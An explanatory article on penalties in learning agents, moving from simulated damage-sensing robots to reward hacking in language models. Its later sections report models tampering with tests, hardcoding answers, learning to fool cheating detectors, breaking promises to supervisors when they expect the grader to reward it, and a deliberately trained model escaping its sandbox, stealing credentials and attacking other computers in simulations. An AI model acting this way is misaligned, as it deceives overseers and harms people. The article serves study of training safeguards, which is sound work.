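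Ameloot's algorithm, A-learning, starts with a list of permitted feature-action pairs. A feature is something the agent can observe, such as "there is a wall ahead". The algorithm permanently deletes any pair that leads to an aversive signal. It also deletes any pair that leads to a state with no permitted actions left, so deletions can spread backwards from a trap to the choices that lead into it.

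The list is finite and deleted pairs never return, so the agent must eventually stop changing it. With ten features and four actions, there can be at most 40 deletions. Ameloot also shows that if some set of pairs avoids every aversive signal from a given starting state, the algorithm preserves it. But a single false alarm permanently removes a useful action. If every action has a tiny chance of triggering a signal, the agent may eventually have no allowed actions left.

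Both this algorithm and MaxPain plan for the worst case, but they define it differently. A-learning takes the worst outcome that chance could produce, so it forbids any action that might cause harm, even if the action usually works. It treats a square as dangerous only when all the square's actions are. MaxPain's punishment side takes the worst action available, so a square counts as painful if any of its actions is. In the grid maze, A-learning would forbid only bumping into walls, whereas MaxPain would also mark the squares near them as painful.

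With the flags, as in the experiment with money, a large penalty has the same effect as a small one. In MaxPain, however, the punishment value grows in proportion to the penalty.

### A body that has to last a working life

In *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (September 2026), Maass studies agents that sense damage to their own bodies. Nociception is the detection of actual or threatened damage, which can happen without a feeling of pain. Each agent has one body and cannot know in advance how fast that body will wear out. Experimenting to find out would cause the wear the agent is meant to avoid.

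The main simulation follows the knees of 2,000 floor layers from age 16 to at most 65. Each year the agent divides its time among eight kinds of working day, which differ in output and in the load they put on the knee. It loses the job if it can no longer produce half of a healthy worker's output. Harmful work produces a damage signal, which gets stronger as the knee wears. The agent maximises output while keeping the total signal from its work below a limit, which Maass derived from the stress at which cartilage begins to fail. The signal affects the agent's choices only through this limit, and the agent's objective contains no penalty for it.

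The agent assumes that work it hasn't felt does no damage, so memory is important. Suppose it can do one job a year, the jobs have outputs of 10, 8 and 6 and felt damage of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the limit on felt damage is 0.38. An agent that remembers every job tries the two most productive ones first, finds both too harmful, and settles on the third. An agent that remembers only its latest job goes back to the most productive one in the third year, because it has forgotten how that job felt.

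Maass ran the same bodies under several approaches. Two of the agents had also been trained beforehand on a whole population of bodies.

| Approach | Age at which the work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no damage signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal, memory of the latest work only | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal and lasting memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Gentle work from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
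| Population-trained, no signal | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Population-trained, signal and memory | 59.9 | 32.9 |

The signal with lasting memory added 4.4 years to the average career. About 69 per cent of the bodies gained years and none lost any, although 23 per cent produced less over the whole career. The agent never went back to heavy work with lasting memory, compared with an average of 6.6 times per career without it.

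The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The 4.4-year gain is over an agent that works at full effort and doesn't know which jobs are gentle. An agent that knew this from the start could work longer without any damage signal, though with less output. For the population-trained agents, the signal and memory added only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54.

Damage sensing helped machines in three simulations. A care robot that lifts patients stayed in service for 323 months with a damage signal and 51 without it. Lasting memory shortened the robot's service by 34 months, because it could already calculate the load of each task from its motors. The signal added 196 months to a rover's service, but simple caution alone would have added 181. In a fleet where each machine had a hidden weakness in one kind of work, 15 per cent of the machines were lost with the full system, 55 per cent without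 the signal and 53 per cent without the memory.

In the fleet, the training objective also subtracted a penalty whenever a machine sensed damage. Removing this penalty while keeping the signal and the memory made no significant difference. The agents needed the information, but the loss of future work already trained them to use it. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* also found that a damage signal helped a robot learn movements when it received the signal as an input, while punishment in its usual form could make learning worse.

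All of Maass's results come from simulation, and the main one reversed when a work rule capped kneeling for everyone. Under that rule, the agents with the signal and memory stopped work about a year earlier on average than those without, and 44 per cent of bodies lost years. The fleet also missed one target set in advance, a loss rate below 15 per cent, under the default training settings.

### What would count as aversion

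An agent that avoids an action may have a lasting aversion to it or may just be choosing the action that scores higher. Avoidance that persists after the penalty stops is one sign of aversion, but a simple learner can show it too. The learner with actions a and b does so if it always chooses the action with the higher estimate. After a long run of +5 from b, two results of −10 lower its estimate for b to about −1.6. It then chooses a forever, even if b would never earn another penalty. A better test would make the agent repeat the action without the penalty and measure how quickly its avoidance fades.

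A real aversion should also carry over to new settings. A robot that has been penalised for hitting one wall should avoid a wall of another colour in another building. It can do this if it learns a rule about a feature, which applies wherever the feature appears, but not if it uses a table with a separate value for every square.

The third sign is resistance to compensation. When reward and punishment share one score, enough food makes up for any shock. With MaxPain's even mixture in the table above, the robot would still cross the open floor 44 per cent of the time however large the reward along the wall. If the robot instead follows whichever value is larger, a big enough reward stops the avoidance completely. The resistance doesn't have to be absolute, since animals accept some pain for enough food, and avoidance that never gives way may be only a reflex or a fixed rule.

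In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of trade-off in language models. They asked models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but told them that the highest-scoring option would bring pain of a stated intensity. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually chose a different option once the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain whatever its intensity.

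These models received only a description of pain, and they had learned from a lot of human writing about people avoiding it, so their choices could be imitations of what a person would do. The choices also don't show whether penalties in training created an aversion, because the game involved no training. Evidence from inside a model would be more informative. Researchers could look for an internal signal that rises with the threatened harm in many settings, then suppress it and see whether the choices change. If they do, the signal is a cause of the avoidance, but this wouldn't show whether the model felt anything.

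### Whether a negative reward is felt

A-learning could pass all of these tests. Its avoidance lasts, applies wherever the same feature appears, and no amount of reward overrides it. But few people would call this aversion pain, since it consists of deleted entries in a list.

The case for moral concern about artificial agents rests on their similarity to animals. According to an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, brains seem to use temporal-difference learning, which updates predictions using the gap between successive estimates, and many artificial agents use it too. If an animal's suffering depends on what its brain does rather than what it is made of, an artificial agent that does some of the same things might matter morally, at least a little.

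One objection is that the sign of a reward is often arbitrary. Adding a constant can remove all the negative numbers from an endless task, but it would be strange if that also removed the suffering. A supporter could reply that pain corresponds to an outcome worse than expected rather than to a negative number. On that view, however, group centring would make pain a routine part of training language models, even when the lowest score is zero.

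Another objection is that in ordinary policy-gradient training, the model does not receive the reward as an input. The reward goes to the program that adjusts the model's parameters. Maass's agents do receive a damage signal while they act, and they remember it, which makes them more like animals in this respect. But Maass states that "nothing affective is implemented" in them. Researchers can build and measure damage sensing and avoidance without settling whether the agents feel pain.

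## Models that learned to cheat on graded tasks

A language model that loses points for tampering with a test might learn to solve problems honestly, or it might learn only to avoid tampering when it is likely to be caught. Both produce the same behaviour in training, so a drop in tampering there doesn't show whether the penalty changed the model's goal.

Reward hacking, the usual name for this kind of cheating, means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from the AI safety institute MIRI, reports that AI agents often write the expected answers into their code or tamper with the automated tests that check it. Some do this while mentioning that they were told not to.

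### When cheating pays

Suppose a cheat earns 1 point if it goes unnoticed and loses f points if a detector catches it. If the detector catches one cheat in five, the average score for cheating is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × f,

which is above zero until f exceeds 4. In general, if the chance of detection is q, the penalty has to exceed (1 − q)/q. This is the same calculation as for guessing on a test, with escaping detection in place of being right.

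The penalty can be smaller if the model has a good alternative to cheating. The last column of this table assumes that honest work succeeds 40 per cent of the time and earns 1 point when it does.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if honest work always fails | Penalty needed if honest work succeeds 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 59 |

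Cheating is therefore most attractive on problems the model can't solve.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a correct, honest solution earns 1 point and submitting nothing earns 0, but the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct, honest solutions, which then score −f. Such a solution scores 0.95 − 0.05f on average, which is 0.75 when f is 4, zero when f is 19 and −4 when f is 99. A designer who uses a huge penalty to make up for a weak detector may therefore teach the model to submit nothing.

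So far the detector has missed cheats at random. Suppose instead that there are five ways to cheat, and the detector always catches one and never catches the other four. If the model uses all five equally often, the detection rate is again 0.2, but no penalty is large enough to stop the cheating. Even a penalty of 1,000 eliminates only the one that gets caught and leaves the reward for the other four unchanged.

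### Penalties based on imperfect detectors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, programming problems with a flaw that let it replace the function meant to test its code. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 per cent of attempts. It learned to exploit the flaw within about 100 training steps, and by the end of training it cheated 79 per cent of the time.

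The researchers then compared two ways of treating attempts that a detector had flagged. One gave them a penalty equal in size to the reward for a correct solution. The other, called screening, left them out of the update.

The penalty only cancelled the reward for a successful cheat, so a caught cheat scored about the same as an attempt that failed without cheating. But because training used group centring, a caught cheat still got a negative weight if other attempts in its group did better. Under screening, it got no weight.

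With a perfect detector, the penalty kept cheating at about zero, while screening let it rise to 0.9 per cent. The researchers suggest that screening left related behaviour in place. Some attempts replaced the test function but also solved the problem, so they did not count as cheating. Training kept rewarding these attempts, and replacing the function became more common.

The researchers also made the perfect detector worse by flipping some of its labels at random. At 90 per cent accuracy, one of three penalised runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15 per cent. Penalties still reduced cheating more than screening did at the same accuracy, but they harmed the model's programming more, probably because some penalties fell on code that didn't cheat.

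A detector's accuracy did not fully predict how well it prevented cheating. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was only 80 per cent accurate during training, yet the model did not learn to cheat in any of the three runs that used it for penalties. Part of this may be luck, since each condition had only three runs.

Later work was less encouraging. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models penalised by a simple probe or by another language model consistently learned to cheat, because they found responses that made the detectors less accurate. Simulated detectors with lower accuracy but unrelated errors worked better. This fits the example with five ways to cheat, since a detector that errs at random doesn't consistently miss any one of them.

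*HACKTRACE* (2026) compares penalties based on several detectors. Late in training with one of the weaker penalties, 46 per cent of the attempts that passed the tests were cheats, compared with 1.5 per cent under the paper's own method. By then, that penalty's detector tended to give cheats lower suspicion scores than honest work. Two of the detectors also gave honest solutions fairly high scores from the start, so a penalty based on them reduced the model's reward for honest work.

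A designer can also update the penalties as new exploits appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that this suppressed exploits that otherwise spread to most of a model's answers. However, the experiment covered only one type of task, and the method can penalise an exploit only after the model starts using it.

### Several goals that fit the same rewards

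Even with a perfect detector, it can be unclear what the model has learned. In an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent played a platform game called CoinRun and earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The researchers discovered this only when they moved the coin. The agent could still play the game well, but it was pursuing the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

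A penalty of 10 for finishing a training level without the coin would have made no difference, because an agent that pursued the coin and an agent that only ran right would both have collected it every time. Training can separate the two goals only on levels where they lead to different actions. On those levels, withholding the reward for the coin already pushes the agent to change its behavior.

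Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research use CoinRun to introduce a similar problem in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). One model might try to do what its developers want, while another, which the researchers call a reward-seeker, might try to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two models behave identically if the grader rewards what the developers want.

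### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell the two kinds of model apart, the team changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They did this by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test.

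They started with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used single quotes in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 70 percentage points. The opposing preference matters because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume its users like the same thing.

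As a check, the team trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target for each model, although the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

The team then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capability training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. The gaps among users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

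In a further test, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

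A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern. The invented documents may have had their own effect, since both of the early version's rates after reading them were well below its rate before. The team suspects that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. The tested versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the model OpenAI released.

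With the second belief, the late version looks fairly honest, but much of its honesty depends on what it thinks the grader wants. If a developer penalised it for breaking promises, it might learn only that this grader wants promises kept. It would then go back to breaking them wherever it believed a different rule applied or nobody was checking. Once it correctly predicted the grader's preferences, it would stop receiving penalties, so training could not push it any further.

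Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support for this prediction from a 2025 study, in which training against misconduct carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They did not test the prediction with a penalty.

Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. For one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat. The increase was smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

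### A Claude model trained on flawed tasks

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately let a large model learn to cheat. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew allowed cheating. They wanted to see what might happen in a real training run if a developer made little effort to find and fix such flaws. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

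In simulated security exercises, Hacker-Opus broke out of the isolated system it was running in, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. One simulation copied the conditions in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

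Yet Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misconduct. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the model refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot or tried to persuade it to escape onto the internet. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader obvious.

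One explanation is that all 80 training environments scored the result, and cheating could raise the score. Training gave the model no similar reason to change its behavior in conversations without a score.

Astral Codex Ten describes two other proposals. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, from plans that a model works out step by step. On this account, reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use, but a plan appears only where it serves the model's goal, and attacking another company's computers rarely helps an ordinary user. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from graders that apply looser written criteria, which it can only flatter. A model may treat people as the second kind of grader, so its misconduct towards them is subtler. The study tested neither proposal.

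*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an earlier Anthropic study, from 2025, in which models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments became misaligned more generally. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that, in the same study, strict instructions against cheating made the problem worse.

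A model that ignored these instructions could still earn the reward, so they were not penalties. A model rewarded for cheating despite a ban may learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Some developers therefore use a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they tell a model during training that cheating is allowed and remove the statement afterwards.

Qi and colleagues did not try to correct Hacker-Opus with penalties. But their results show that a developer who did would have to test it with a visible grader and a chance to cheat. They say that ordinary tests of the model's conduct hardly reveal that anything is wrong.

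### Retraining on good examples

Whether a model misbehaves can also depend on much less obvious features of a prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) built on an earlier discovery that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user start to give harmful or hateful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

The team trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then retrained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They tested it with eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. After 10,000 examples, the share of bad answers was close to zero. But when the prompt asked the model to format its answer as Python code, bad answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41 per cent.

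This retraining on good examples was not a penalty, because nothing in it lowered the score of a bad answer. The effect is also small. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41 per cent is about ten answers out of 2,400. Two of the questions accounted for much of the problem. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers with the same prompt.

The effect was much larger when the team mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. After training on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent good conversation, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the ordinary questions, but to 25 per cent when the prompt asked for Python formatting. In another experiment, the model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip were bad,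 but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were.

A penalty could easily leave the same gap. Once a model behaves well in ordinary conversation, it gives almost no bad answers there to penalize. Bad answers at a rate of 0.41 per cent would appear about once in 244 attempts, and only if the developer included prompts with Python formatting.

### A penalty tested on other tasks

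Few experiments add a penalty for cheating and then test the model on different tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a number puzzle. The model has to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target. It receives a file for its solution and a file with the test, and it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept any answer.

The researchers trained several models to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 per cent of which were cheats. Reinforcement learning then increased the cheating, and one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96 per cent of the puzzles.

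They then repeated this model's training with a penalty for cheating. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0 and a cheat earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Detection was perfect, because every cheat changed part of a file the model was supposed to leave alone. Cheating fell below 20 per cent, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles honestly.

The improvement carried over to two sets of ordinary programming problems. As the penalty increased, the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on LeetCodeDataset. The cheats there mostly took a form that the penalty had never been applied to, such as copying the expected answers into the program.

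That is some evidence of a broader change, but it comes from one model. On HumanEval the penalised model still cheated much more than the original model, which had a rate of 3 per cent. The new problems also resembled the training puzzles. They came with the same two files and a statement that the model would be rewarded only if the test passed. The experiment doesn't show how the model would behave in a conversation or without a visible test.

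The scoring was also unusually mild towards cheating, because an attempt caught cheating always scored higher than an honest failure. For example, a group of eight attempts might contain two honest solutions, three cheats and three honest failures.

| p | Score for a cheat | Group average | Cheat's score minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.53 | +0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | +0.06 |
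| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.09 |

Only the largest penalty makes cheating less likely in this group. If the group contains no honest solution, cheating becomes more likely under all three penalties. For example, with three cheats and five failures, GRPO gives each cheat a weight of +1.29 at every tested value of p, because the group has only two distinct grades. A penalty above 1 would have graded cheats below honest failures, but the researchers did not try one.

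Removing examples of cheating from the imitation data worked better than any of the penalties. The model then hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles honestly, the best result in the comparison.

There is also some evidence from a larger model. Wong and colleagues mention that in Anthropic's 2025 study, a penalty with accurate detection limited the spread from cheating to other misconduct. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning is riskier, because it may learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

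### Prohibitions and positive values

These experiments are relevant to a disagreement about what training should aim for. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that positive values are more robust and last longer than prohibitions. A system that has learned to value something will look for more of it, and its plans will tend to keep that value in use. If it has learned only to avoid something, it has no such reason to keep applying the prohibition and may look for a way around it.

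One objection is that only differences in reward matter. Subtracting the same constant from every score can turn rewards into penalties without changing which action is better, so describing one scheme as a positive value and the other as a prohibition would only be a choice of words.

As with the robot near the pit, the constant does matter if the system can skip the choice and score zero, because it then has an incentive to take on a task that earns points and avoid one that only loses them.

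One reply to the objection is that it holds for optimal policies, and trained systems are not optimal. Training strengthens or weakens tendencies in the order they happen to appear. Rewarding a system for approaching juice strengthens whatever led it to the juice, and that tendency may carry over to new places. A negative reward weakens the same tendency without strengthening any particular alternative, so what replaces it depends on what the system was already inclined to do. Two sets of rewards with the same best policy could therefore produce systems that behave differently in new settings.

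The first part of this reply is well supported. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, penalising only wrong answers gave the same average update at the start as rewarding only correct ones, but it led to a model with more varied answers. That doesn't show that positive values last longer, since rewarding success narrowed the model's behaviour in this case.

CoinRun is a problem for the stronger claim because a positive value can last and still be the wrong one. The agent learned from a positive reward and acquired a tendency that lasted when the setting changed, but the tendency was to run to the right. Similarly, Hacker-Opus learned to pursue a high score and did so in situations that its designers had not trained it on.

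A different weakness of prohibitions is that a model that learns not to rewrite one test file may cheat in another way, as the models that evaded their detectors did. Rewarding honest solutions discourages every way of cheating at once, but only if the grader can recognise an honest solution, and such a grader could also penalise every cheat.

In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a bonus for honest work and the other with a penalty for cheating. The difference in reward between honest work and cheating would be the same for both copies. They would then remove the bonus and the penalty, continue training, and compare how quickly each copy returned to cheating, on both familiar and new tasks. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.
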